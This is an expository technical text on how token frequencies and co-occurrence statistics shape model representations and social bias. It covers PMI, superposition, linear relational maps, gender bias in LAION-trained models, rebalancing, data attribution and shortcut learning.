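A language model is a classifier with one class per token, and its class frequencies are far more uneven than those in most image experiments. *TIDE* (Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the most frequent 1% of tokens make up about 80% of text. Tokens are also the model's inputs, so the arrangement of their vectors depends on both how often each token appears and which tokens appear together.

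### From counts to directions

Suppose someone goes through a text that has only four content words and counts every pair that occurs close together. The resulting table is a co-occurrence matrix. This invented one covers 1,000 pairs:

| | snow | ski | beach | surf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| snow | 256 | 64 | 64 | 16 |
| ski | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| beach | 64 | 16 | 256 | 64 |
| surf | 16 | 4 | 64 | 16 |

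"Snow" appears near "beach" as often as near "ski". But "beach" is four times as common as "ski", so chance alone would put it there four times as often. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this:

$$\text{PMI}(i,j) = \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}$$

*P_ij* is the share of all pairs that consist of words *i* and *j*, and *P_i* is the share of word *i*. For "snow" and "ski" the ratio is 0.064/(0.4 × 0.1) = 1.6, which gives a PMI of 0.47. For "snow" and "beach" the ratio is 0.064/(0.4 × 0.4) = 0.4, which gives a PMI of −0.92. Every other pair in the table has one of these two PMI values, depending on whether its words belong to the same season.

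An eigendecomposition splits the PMI matrix into components, each of which has a strength and assigns a number to every word. The strongest component here has a strength of 2.77 and assigns 0.5 to "snow" and "ski" and −0.5 to "beach" and "surf". The only other component assigns all four words the same number, so it doesn't separate them. Multiplying each component's numbers by the square root of its strength gives the words' coordinates. On the strongest component, these are 0.83 for the winter words and −0.83 for the summer words. This component is a direction for season, although nobody labelled the words by season. "Snow" and "ski" also have the same coordinates, because PMI divides out how common each word is.

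Word2vec, a 2013 method that learns one vector per word from nearby words, produces roughly these coordinates. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains that word2vec's vectors approximate the strongest components of a matrix very close to PMI, and that the number of dimensions determines how many components fit.

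Language models predict the next token from a whole context, but the mathematics is similar. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, used the free-feature model, which gives each context its own freely chosen vector. They trained it on sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". The strongest component separated plants from animals, and the next separated mammals such as dogs from other animals such as trout. With squared error, the model learns stronger components first, as do the linear networks of Saxe and colleagues.

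In this theory, the directions that the vectors approach after very long training depend only on which words ever follow a context, not on how often they do. Training of large language models stops well before that limit, so frequencies still matter. The theory also assumes at least as many dimensions as words, which no large model has.

### Why the months form a circle

When researchers plot a language model's vectors for the twelve months along their two strongest components, the months form a circle in calendar order. Karkada and colleagues trace this to a symmetry in text, where two months' rate of co-occurrence depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year.

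The four seasons are enough to show why. Suppose each season has an association of 0.9 with itself, 0.1 with its neighbours and −0.5 with the opposite season:

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.1&-0.5&0.1\\0.1&0.9&0.1&-0.5\\-0.5&0.1&0.9&0.1\\0.1&-0.5&0.1&0.9\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying *M* by (1, 0, −1, 0) gives 1.4 times the same list, which makes it a component with strength 1.4. By symmetry, (0, 1, 0, −1) is also a component with strength 1.4. Using these two components as axes places the seasons on a circle, with spring at the right, summer at the top, autumn at the left and winter at the bottom. The component that alternates between seasons, (1, −1, 1, −1), has a strength of only 0.2.

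With twelve months, the components are sine and cosine waves that complete one, two, three or more cycles a year. Karkada and colleagues found that the association between months fades roughly exponentially with distance, and derived the size of each wave:

$$a_n=\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2\pi^2n^2}}$$

Here *n* is the number of cycles per year and *σ* measures how slowly the association fades, in units of half a year. With *σ* = 1, the yearly wave accounts for 3.7 times as much variance as the twice-yearly one, which is why the circle dominates the plot. Historical years don't wrap around, so the same theory predicts that they form an open curve.

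The predicted shapes matched those of word vectors trained on Wikipedia and the internal vectors of the language model Gemma 2 2B, but the theory didn't predict their overall size accurately. The Wikipedia curve for historical years has kinks at the two world wars because so many articles discuss them. "May" was out of place among the word vectors because it is also a verb, but Gemma could use the prompt to distinguish the month from the verb.

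For US states, the evidence is a visual comparison of maps. Karkada and colleagues left out Gemma's strongest component because it distinguished states with two-token names, such as New York. The number of tokens in a state's name was therefore a stronger feature of the latent space than geography.

They then removed the direct evidence for the circle by replacing every month–month co-occurrence count with the value expected by chance. Word vectors with 1,000 dimensions, from a vocabulary of 25,000 words, still arranged the months in a circle in the right order. Other words carry the same information. For example, "ski" occurs more often with "December", and "beach" with "August". Adding ten highly seasonal words to the twelve months was enough to recover the order, but adding the numbers "one" to "seventeen" was not.

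The seasonal components grow stronger in proportion to the number of seasonal words, but the deleted block always has 144 entries. So with enough seasonal words, deleting the block hardly changes the strongest components. Karkada and colleagues tested this only on word vectors and did not retrain a transformer on altered text.

Deleting the sentences that state an association may not remove the association. Karkada and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which word vectors could still complete analogies such as king–queen after researchers had removed every sentence containing both words. Deleting every sentence that pairs "nurse" with "she" could likewise leave much of the association in place, because many other words would still connect the two.

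### More words than dimensions

Llama 3 8B, an open language model, has a vocabulary of over 128,000 tokens, but its vectors have only 4,096 numbers each (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026, *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*). At most 4,096 directions can be at right angles to one another, so some token directions have to overlap, which is called superposition. Formally, a set of features is in superposition if each feature's direction overlaps with another's and some decoder can still recover all their values accurately.

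If feature *j* has the value *f_j* and the direction *w_j*, the representation is the sum of all *f_j w_j*. Reading it along the direction of feature *i* gives

$$w_i\cdot h=\lVert w_i\rVert^2f_i+\sum_{j\neq i}(w_i\cdot w_j)\,f_j$$

The sum on the right is the interference: every other active feature adds to the reading in proportion to its overlap with *w_i*.

If features are rare, a network can filter out most of the interference between them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two independent features, each either 0 or 1, that share the single number *h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂. ReLU applied to *h* recovers *f*₁, and ReLU applied to −*h* recovers *f*₂, unless both features are present and cancel out. If each is present in 1% of inputs, this happens once in 10,000 inputs, and the ReLU readout explains 99% of each feature's variance. A linear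 readout, such as a linear probe, explains at most 50%, however rare the features are.

Features in real text are not independent. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of this dependence in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on Wikipedia passages from WikiText-103. Each input was a list of 10,000 zeros and ones showing which of the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding common function words, appeared in a passage. The network compressed this list to between a few hundred and a thousand numbers, then reconstructed it using the same weights and a ReLU.

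The network represented words that occur together as directions that point partly the same way, so they reinforce each other. When "December" and "Christmas" are both in a passage, for example, "December" strengthens the signal for "Christmas". When all twelve months are present, their contributions nearly cancel, so the network doesn't wrongly detect "Christmas". The months again formed a circle, and a linear decoder recovered them with 98% of their variance explained.

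Tight compression and weight decay both favour this arrangement. To keep 10,000 words apart by filtering, a network needs a direction of about unit length for each word, so its squared weights add up to about 10,000. If it keeps only the *m* strongest patterns of correlation, its squared weights add up to *m*. In the experiment, words formed clear clusters by meaning when the network represented each passage with 200 numbers. The clusters were weaker with 800 numbers but reappeared when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay.

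"Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members are an example of a word group that depends on its context. These words are too rare to get nearly independent directions. The network could barely reconstruct "Beatles" from that word alone, but in new passages it explained over half of the word's variance. Context improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contained the word. When similar words appeared without "Beatles", a negative constant and the ReLU suppressed most of the false signal for it.

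A word's frequency affected whether a linear decoder was enough to recover it. In a network that represented each passage with 800 numbers, a linear decoder could explain at least half of the variance of the 522 most frequent words. For another 4,073 words, only a nonlinear decoder could explain that much.

An association learned this way is part of how the network stores the words. The overlap between "Lennon" and "Beatles" makes "Beatles" readable, so there is no separate link between them to delete. If a language model stores "nurse" partly through its overlap with words for women, removing that overlap could also remove some of the information that identifies "nurse". Prieto and colleagues did not test this in a language model, and their network reconstructs a passage instead of predicting what comes next.

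*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that the loss caused by overlapping directions falls in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions, largely regardless of how feature frequencies are distributed.

Such shapes can also form without correlations in the data. Prieto and colleagues also trained a network to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock. Each pair of numbers appeared only once, so the data had no correlations, yet the network's representations of the numbers formed a circle because sines and cosines are useful for this kind of addition. A circle in latent space therefore doesn't by itself prove that word counts produced it.

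### How often a fact must appear before it becomes linear

*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) examines how often two terms must appear together before a model represents the relation between them in a simple, linear form. The study used 25 factual relations, such as a country's capital or a person's mother, with 10,488 different subjects and objects. The analysis excludes one relation because 74% of its answers were the same.

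In the sentence "Miles Davis plays the", the subject is "Miles Davis" and the object is "trumpet". A model turns the subject's vector *s* in a middle layer into a final vector *o* from which it predicts "trumpet". The steps in between are nonlinear, but for some relations one linear map works for nearly every subject:

$$o\approx\beta Ws+b$$

To find *W*, Merullo and colleagues calculated how fast each number in *o* changes with each number in *s*, and averaged the result over eight examples of the relation. The constant *b* is the average of *o* − *Ws*. They also chose a scaling factor *β* for each relation, because *W* tends to underestimate the slope.

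They scored each map on faithfulness and causality. Faithfulness is the share of cases where the map gives the same answer as the model. Causality is the share of cases where the map can be used to edit a subject's vector so that the model gives a chosen different answer, such as "guitar" for Miles Davis. They preferred causality because a map can score well on faithfulness when the model gives the same answer for every subject.

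A co-occurrence here means that a subject and object appeared in the same training sequence. For the two OLMo models, which have public training data, co-occurrences were counted at eight points in training, up to about two trillion tokens. For GPT-J, the counts came from its full dataset. The number of co-occurrences, averaged over a relation, had a correlation of 0.82 with causality, compared with 0.66 for the subject's frequency alone and 0.59 for the object's.

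Above a certain average count, causality generally exceeded 0.9, which the researchers treat as nearly linear:

| Model | Weights | Average co-occurrences needed |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 7 billion | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | about 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | 1 billion | about 4,000 |

In the OLMo models, it didn't matter when in training a relation reached the co-occurrence threshold. A relation with enough co-occurrences could be nearly linear after only 41 billion tokens.

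A model can also answer correctly without representing a relation linearly. Given a few examples, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but causality was only 44%. Each star and its constellation had appeared together in the training data about 21 times on average.

#### Estimating the training data from the representation

Merullo and colleagues also used linearity to estimate counts. They trained a regression model on one language model to estimate how often terms had appeared in its training data, then applied it to another language model. The table gives the share of estimates within a factor of ten of the true count.

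| Information used | Object counts, GPT-J | Object counts, OLMo-7B | Pair counts, GPT-J | Pair counts, OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probabilities, accuracy and linear-map scores | 65% | 49% | 76% | 68% |
| Answer probabilities and accuracy only | 42% | 41% | 66% | 60% |
| Average count in the training set | 31% | 41% | 57% | 67% |

The linear-map scores clearly helped estimate object counts in GPT-J, but for pairs in OLMo-7B they were barely better than always guessing the average. Individual estimates could also be far off. "Princess Diana" appears 27,094 times in GPT-J's data, but the method estimated 5,826 with Prince William as the subject and 131 with Prince Harry. The method is better suited to roughly describing an undisclosed dataset than to counting a particular name.

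#### What else makes a relation linear

Three models are too few to show how the threshold depends on model size. The thresholds also apply to averages over whole relations, not to single facts. Merullo and colleagues measured the counts without changing them, so other properties of common relations could explain part of the correlation.

How well a linear map captures a relation between words may depend on how many partners each word can have. *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces* (2026) found nearly perfect linear maps for one-to-one relations, such as a verb and its past tense, but worse ones for relations where a word can have several partners.

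Another factor is how prominent the answer already is in the subject's vector. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, studied 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B, where faithfulness was 87.5% for a country's capital but 7.5% for a person's father. They put each subject into the neutral prompt "… is known for" and estimated which words its vector made likely, without using the relation. Faithfulness tended to be higher when the model's eventual answer ranked higher among these words (correlation 0.74). The general frequency of the answer's first token did not predict faithfulness (correlation −0.11).

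This is compatible with the earlier result, because Rohweder and colleagues estimated that frequency from the model's own probabilities after generic phrases, while the strongest predictor for Merullo and colleagues was how often subject and object appear together. The two findings may describe the same process, since frequent co-occurrence could make "Paris" prominent in the vector for "France". Consistent with this, *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) found that linear maps from subject vectors identified the right attribute 53–55% of the time in three other language models, compared with 14–18% for always choosing the most common answer. That test included only facts the models could already recall.

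It is less clear whether the thresholds apply to stereotypes. Merullo and colleagues left out non-factual relations because "pilot" doesn't map to "man" as "France" maps to "Paris", even though language models associate pilots with men. Direct comparisons of counts with gender associations come mainly from image-text models.

### Where rare words end up

Prediction errors change a token's input vector only when the token appears in the current batch of text. Jaiswal and colleagues estimate that in 200 billion tokens of training text, the rarest tokens appear about 1,660 times and the most common ones about 1.66 billion times. With their batches of 16,384 tokens, training has about 12 million steps, and each step updates a vector at most once, so a common token's vector gets roughly 7,000 times as many updates as a rare one's. They describe the gap in updates as millionfold, but that figure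 is the gap in occurrences.

In their language model with one billion weights, the vectors of rare tokens were shorter on average and kept shrinking while those of common tokens grew. Weight decay could contribute to this, as it did in the two-weight network. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which weight decay disproportionately harmed rare tokens without visibly affecting the average training loss.

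The length of a token's vector is not a reliable sign of how rare the token is, because the relationship between length and frequency differs across models. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cites earlier work in which frequent tokens had shorter vectors than rare ones. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) examined OLMo-1B early in training and found that output vector length rose with token frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences, then fell. The input vectors had barely moved from their random starting values.

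A vector's position relative to other words is more informative. Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*, tracked the input vectors of Pythia-12B and OLMo-7B across 339 training checkpoints. They divided the 1,000 most frequent words into ten groups by frequency and compared the distances between words at the start and end of training. Only the top 100 words had lost all trace of their random starting positions. The other groups retained some trace, even though their words are also common relative to the whole vocabulary.

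Rare words moved further with each occurrence. They also kept improving after the overall structure had settled at about 15% of training. The largest movements after that point brought rare technical nouns closer to their plurals. This fits *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026), which reports that models learn rare tokens substantially later than common ones.

Words of similar frequency rank also drifted closer together throughout training. PMI removes the effect of frequency from the toy map of seasonal words, but some of it remains in real models. Papadimitriou and Prince could not fully separate this effect from grammar, because the most frequent words are mostly function words such as "the" and "of". A 2021 study cited in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reported that rare words in BERT occupied less varied regions of the latent space, which distorted measures of their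 similarity to other words.

Jaiswal and colleagues argue that models can also lose the distinction between similar tokens inside the network. When they swapped "ibuprofen" for "acetaminophen" in the same sentence, the distance between the two hidden vectors stayed close to zero until the last few layers. The distances between years such as 1847 and 1849 were small even at the end. The distances were also small for "their" and "there", which are both common, so rarity can't be the whole explanation. But networks can still use a distinction that barely affects distances, as Lampinen and colleagues' networks did.

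Many rare words have no vector of their own, because the tokenizer splits them into fragments. *Nichelle and Nancy* (2023) found that first names kept as a single token were generally more frequent in the training text, and that white male names were more likely to be single tokens. Asian names often were too, perhaps because they averaged 4.4 letters, compared with about 6.5 for Black names and 6.4 for Hispanic names. A model has to represent the other names using fragments that also appear in unrelated words.

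## How much of a model's bias can be traced to counts in its training data

To compare a model's associations with counts in its training data, researchers need to know who appears in that data. Captions are easy to search, but web images come without labels for the people in them. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labeled the people in a public collection of about 400 million captioned images. They then tested how well counts from the collection predict gender bias in models that match images with text and in models that generate images.

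### Labelling 200 million people

The researchers' copy of the dataset contained the 376 million image-caption pairs that were still online in 2022. An object detector drew a box around each person it found. The researchers discarded boxes less than 30 pixels wide or high because gender is hard to recognise in them, which left 199,931,986 boxes in about 108 million images. A human annotator checked 200 images and judged 82.5% entirely correct. Another 10% had a box around something other than a person, and 7.5% lacked a box for at least one person.

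Three multimodal models, which accept both images and text, sorted 3 million of the boxes into "female", "male", "mixed" and "unclear". Girrbach and colleagues used 100,000 of the boxes on which the models agreed to train and test a smaller classifier, which then labelled the whole dataset. It was 97.2% accurate on the test boxes. A second classifier assigned seven categories of race or ethnicity and was 87.4% accurate. The researchers found training examples for it by searching the captions for keywords such as country names, and kept a box only if all three models assigned it the category that matched the keyword.

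These scores are inflated because the test used only boxes on which the models had already agreed. As a separate check, two people labelled 648 images. Agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. For race and ethnicity, kappa was 0.654 between the two people and averaged 0.638 between a person and the classifier. The classifier agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, but disagreements were common, for instance about who looked White, Latino or Middle Eastern. For gender, the classifier never confused male and female, though it sometimes inferred a gender from clothing where the annotators chose "unclear". All the labels describe how people look to others, which may differ from how they identify.

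### Who appears with which words

About 42% of the boxes show men and 35% show women. About 28% show people labelled White, roughly four times as many as the next largest group, Black. In more than half of the boxes, the person's race or ethnicity is unclear.

Girrbach and colleagues also collected all images whose captions contain one of 63 crime-related words and compared each group's share of these images with its share of the whole dataset.

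| Perceived group | Change in share among images with crime words |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

A caption with one of these words may not accuse the person in the picture of anything. The list includes "prosecution", "acquittal" and "battery", which can also mean a power source. But a model that learns to match pictures with captions learns to pair the word with the picture either way. Leaving out captions with a neutral tone, negative captions were also more common for men (33%) than for women (21%), and most common for people labelled Middle Eastern (40%).

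### From counts to model bias

CLIP, the image-text model in the test, uses two networks to place images and texts in the same latent space. Training pulls the vectors of matching images and captions together and pushes mismatched ones apart. A word that often appears in captions for pictures of men should therefore end up closer to pictures of men.

For each of 2,261 social categories, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", the researchers took the images in the data that showed only women or only men and had the word in their caption. They calculated the share of these images that showed women. Each category had to appear at least 100 times.

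Next they measured CLIP's bias for the same category *c*, using a set *F* of pictures of women and a set *M* of pictures of men:

$$d(c)=\frac{\bar{s}_F-\bar{s}_M}{\sigma}$$

Here *s̄_F* and *s̄_M* are the average cosine similarities between the category's vector and the pictures in each set, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the similarities over both sets together.

Suppose the vector for "sailor" has an average cosine similarity of 0.20 with the pictures of women and 0.22 with those of men, and the similarities have a standard deviation of 0.02. Then *d* is −1, so "sailor" leans male by one standard deviation.

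Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text prompts, allows a more direct measurement. The researchers used the prompt "A picture of a sailor", aimed for 100 images that each showed exactly one person, and calculated the share of women.

The last step was to fit a straight line that predicts the model's bias from the share of women in the data. For CLIP, the line explained 71% of the variance between categories (an *R*² of 0.71) when the pictures in *F* and *M* came from LAION-400M, and 57% and 64% with pictures from two other datasets. For two versions of Stable Diffusion, *R*² was 0.64 and 0.63. These versions were trained on parts of a larger collection, LAION-5B, so the counts used for them come from a similar dataset rather than their own training data.

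*R*² describes only the differences between categories. A straight line would fit just as well if a model moved every category 20 points towards men or doubled every skew. A high *R*² therefore doesn't mean that a model reproduces the proportions in its data, or that deleting the counted co-occurrences would remove 60–70% of its bias. The result is a correlation, because nobody changed the counts and retrained the models. It also covers only a male–female label. A similar test for race was inconclusive because too few categories occurred often enough with people who were not White.

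The line also fits poorly within some narrow groups of words. Of 59 crime words, all but "felony" lean male in both the data and CLIP. But how strongly a crime word leans male in the data is a poor predictor of how strongly it does so in CLIP.

### What the straight line misses

Replacing the linear fit with a cubic curve raised *R*² by only one to three percentage points, though the curve fits some patterns better. Categories that are heavily male in the data are even more male in CLIP than a line would predict, and balanced categories tend to lean male. Stable Diffusion still generates mostly men for many categories that have mostly women in the data.

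Indirect co-occurrence may matter more. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) suggest that CLIP could associate pilots with men even if "pilot" appeared equally often with both sexes, because cockpits resemble machines and machines appear with men elsewhere in the data. Indirect links also kept the months arranged in a circle in word vectors after Karkada and colleagues removed the direct co-occurrence counts. Girrbach and colleagues didn't measure indirect links, so it isn't known how much of the remaining 30–40% these links explain.

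### Amplification and mismatched prompts

A model amplifies a bias if its outputs are more skewed than its training data. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, measured this for 62 occupations in Stable Diffusion. If *T* is the percentage of women in the training images for an occupation and *G* the percentage in the generated ones, the amplification is

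$$A = |G-50| - |T-50|$$

If 25% of the engineers in the training images are women but only 10% of the generated ones are, *A* is 40 − 25 = 15 points. The average was 12.57 points when the researchers compared short prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", with all training images whose captions name the occupation. It shrank as they made the comparison fairer:

| Training captions | Prompts | Average amplification (points) |
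|---|---|---|
| All that name the occupation | Short prompts | 12.57 |
| Only those without gender words | Short prompts | 8.66 |
| Only those most similar to the prompt | Short prompts | 6.76 |
| Most similar, without gender words | Short prompts | 4.35 |
| All that name the occupation | The captions themselves | 0.68 |

Captions mention gender more often when it is unexpected. Among pictures of mechanics, 68% of captions for women specify gender, compared with 30% for men. If 25 of 100 mechanics in the training images are women, removing the captions that specify gender leaves 8 women and about 52 men, or 13% women. A model that reproduced this subset exactly would seem to amplify the bias by 12 points relative to all 100 images. Girrbach and colleagues' counts include captions that specify gender, but their prompts don't specify it, so this mismatch could also account for some of their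 unexplained variance.

After both restrictions, amplification was still 8.72 points for the prompt "A portrait photo of" an occupation. The averages also leave out occupations that lean male in the data and female in the outputs, or the reverse. *Fair Diffusion* (2023) reports that, in the same family of models, outputs did not differ from the training data in a uniform direction. The gender bias for coaches matched the training data, while the bias for designers was smaller than in the data.

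Settings that have nothing to do with training can change the result as well. Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes it step by step. At each step, the network estimates a score, the direction in which to change the image to make it more probable. To follow the prompt more closely, engineers exaggerate the prompt's effect with a guidance strength *w*:

guided score = (1 + *w*) × score with prompt − *w* × score without prompt

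Suppose men make up 80% of surgeons in the training images but half of all people, so the odds that a surgeon is a man are 4 to 1. If sampling followed the guidance rule exactly, a weight of *w* = 1 would square these odds to 16 to 1, or 94% men. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) expected strong guidance to increase bias and extra randomness to reduce it. They found that sampling settings alone can amplify or reduce a trained model's bias.

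Classifiers amplify bias mainly when the group is easier to recognise than the class, according to a 2022 study cited in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026). This fits the tendency of networks to represent easy features more strongly.

Training on generated text can also amplify a model's bias. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) measures the gap between a language model's loss on men's and women's biographies over repeated rounds of such training. Between the first and last of six recorded rounds, the gap grew from 0.10 to 0.19 for comedians and from 0.50 to 0.57 for dietitians, but shrank from 0.04 to 0.03 for dentists.

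### When later training overrides the counts

In language models, training-data counts seem to predict bias best before fine-tuning. *How far can bias go?* (2024) compares the gender shares of occupations in Dolma, the training text of OLMo 7B, with those in the model's outputs. The two correlate strongly, and women are even rarer in the outputs than in the text.

Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, followed a later model, OLMo 3, through three further stages of training, first on example answers, then on preferences between answers, and finally on tasks with checkable solutions. They asked for stories about workers in 15 occupations without giving a gender. The odds that the worker was a woman were 2.31 times the base model's after the first stage, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. If half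 the workers in the base model's stories were women, odds 3.14 times as high would raise that share to 76%.

The counts don't explain this increase. Female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones in the example answers, and most mentions of the 15 occupations referred to men. Part of the first jump could come from the prompts, because the base model continued a first-person description while the later versions received an instruction. The later versions all had the same prompts, but the increase between them is less certain. Occupational stereotypes persisted through all three stages, and carpenters and mechanics were still among the least likely to be women.

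### Rebalancing the data

The most direct test of whether counts cause a bias is to change them and train again. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues did this in over 150 image-text models, most of them trained on a billion image-text pairs. They chose a weight *q* for each pair so that, on average,

$$q\,(s-\pi)\,y = 0$$

Here *s* is 1 if the pair shows or mentions a woman and 0 otherwise, *π* is the target share of women, and *y* is 1 if the pair involves a given occupation. If 90 of 100 nurses are women and the target is half, the method could keep all ten men and ten of the 90 women. Across the whole dataset, it kept about 90% of the pairs.

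Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also trained SigLIP, a variant of CLIP with a different loss, on 10 billion examples. They showed it one picture of a man and one of a woman and had it choose which person matched a given occupation. For the occupation with the largest gap, the table gives the difference between how often it chose the man and how often it chose the woman, where zero would mean it chose them equally often.

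| Test pictures | Original data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| MIAP | 28.4 | 20.5 |

Balancing reduced the largest gap by 12–28%, so the counts cause some of the bias, but most of the gap remained. The model's accuracy in recognising objects and matching captions rose slightly. Balancing didn't significantly change how well the study's CLIP models could tell men from women, whereas erasing gender from the embeddings is meant to remove that ability.

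The researchers also tried to break indirect links by balancing words such as "computer" and "briefcase". This reduced the CLIP models' general tendency to favour "man" over "woman" for unrelated images. But it left a stronger link between gender and occupation than balancing occupations alone did, probably because the method couldn't satisfy so many conditions at once.

The model's general preference for "man" depended on the data it saw last, even if that was only the final 10% of training, while its association of gender with occupations depended on how long it had trained on balanced data, whether early or late. A short round of fine-tuning on balanced data can therefore correct the general preference but leave much of the occupational bias in place.

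Giving a rare group more weight is simpler than breaking an association. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) describes a dataset in which rare languages together made up 0.8% of the examples. Raising each one to 1%, a 28-fold increase for Telugu, which started at 0.036%, improved results in the rare languages and slightly worsened results in common ones.

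There is still no reliable way to calculate the right mix of training data in advance. If developers want an image generator to show women in a profession in proportion to their actual share of it, matching the training data to that share isn't enough, and Biderman and colleagues know of no training method that achieves this.

### Tracing one prediction to training examples

Counts describe a whole dataset, while data attribution traces a single prediction to individual training examples. It often uses influence functions, which Koh and Liang applied to neural networks in 2017, according to *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026).

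At the end of training, the average gradient of the loss is ideally zero. Giving one example *z* a little extra weight *ε* disturbs this balance, and the network's weights *θ* have to move until the gradient is zero again. The Hessian *H*, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. The weights therefore change by about −*ε* *H*⁻¹∇*ℓ*(*z*). Deleting one of *n* examples corresponds to *ε* = −1/*n*, so the loss on a test case changes by about

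$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla \ell(z_{\text{test}})^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z)$$

If the result is positive, deleting the example would make the prediction worse, so the example helped.

The estimate can be wrong even for a model with a single weight. Suppose the training values are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, and the loss is half the squared error, so the model learns their average, 2. The gradient for the 10 is 2 − 10 = −8 and *H* is 1, so the formula predicts that deleting the 10 will change the weight by −8/5 = −1.6. The true change is −2. With thousands of examples this error would be negligible, but it returns when researchers delete a large group, and biases that come from frequencies involve such groups. If the data were five 0s and five 10s, deleting all the 10s would lower the average from 5 to 0, while the summed estimates predict a drop of only 2.5.

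Large models add further problems. The Hessian of a network with eight billion weights would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers use approximations such as EK-FAC, which replaces the Hessian with much smaller matrices. Training also usually stops before the gradient reaches zero. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting the data.

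Researchers can avoid using the Hessian by training many networks on random subsets of the data, then using regression to estimate how each example's presence affects a prediction. This takes many full training runs, which usually require too much compute for a large language model. Biderman and colleagues also point out that retraining on shuffled data estimates an example's effect on a typical network, while other methods estimate its effect on one existing network. In a single run, examples seen later tend to have more influence.

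Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, reverse the procedure. They train the finished model slightly towards a text it has generated, and slightly away from it, and measure how the loss on each training example changes. This works for very small steps of plain gradient descent because learning from *A* changes the loss on *B* by as much as learning from *B* changes the loss on *A*. Tracing one text therefore takes only a few updates, followed by a pass over the training examples.

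*Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) tests, on Llama 3 8B, a method that learns how much weight to give each part of the network when scoring training examples. For each of 500 generated texts, the researchers searched 99,642 passages from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, for the one with the most influence. They then trained the model for one step on that passage and measured how much more probable the generated text became. Passages chosen with the learned weights had a larger effect than those chosen without them. But the researchers only assumed that Llama had been trained on OpenWebText. The test also measures the effect of training on a passage again, so it doesn't show what the model would have written if that passage had never been in its training data.

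The choice of attribution method can also affect the answer. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one type of method may give an incomplete picture, and that someone could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make about the data.

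## Shortcuts: when the right features are learned but outweighed

A classifier that labels a duck in a field as a landbird may never have learned what ducks look like, or it may compute the right features but give them too little weight in the readout. Replacing a readout takes minutes, while learning new features means retraining the whole network, often with new data. Researchers have studied the difference between these failures mainly on the image datasets Waterbirds and CelebA.

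### Two datasets with a known shortcut

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of forests, lakes and the ocean. Most training birds have their usual background, but in the validation and test sets, each kind of bird appears equally often on both. For CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the task is to tell blond hair from any other colour, and gender is the spurious feature. Nobody arranged this correlation: few of the men in the collection are blond. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the number of images in each group:

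| Dataset | Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| CelebA | Woman, not blond | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| CelebA | Man, not blond | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
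| CelebA | Blond woman | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
| CelebA | Blond man | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |

A rule that uses only the background gets 3,498 + 1,057 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images right, or 95%. It gets every bird on the unusual background wrong, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%. On the test set it would be right half the time, but researchers usually weight the test groups by their share of the training set, which brings its average accuracy back to 95%.

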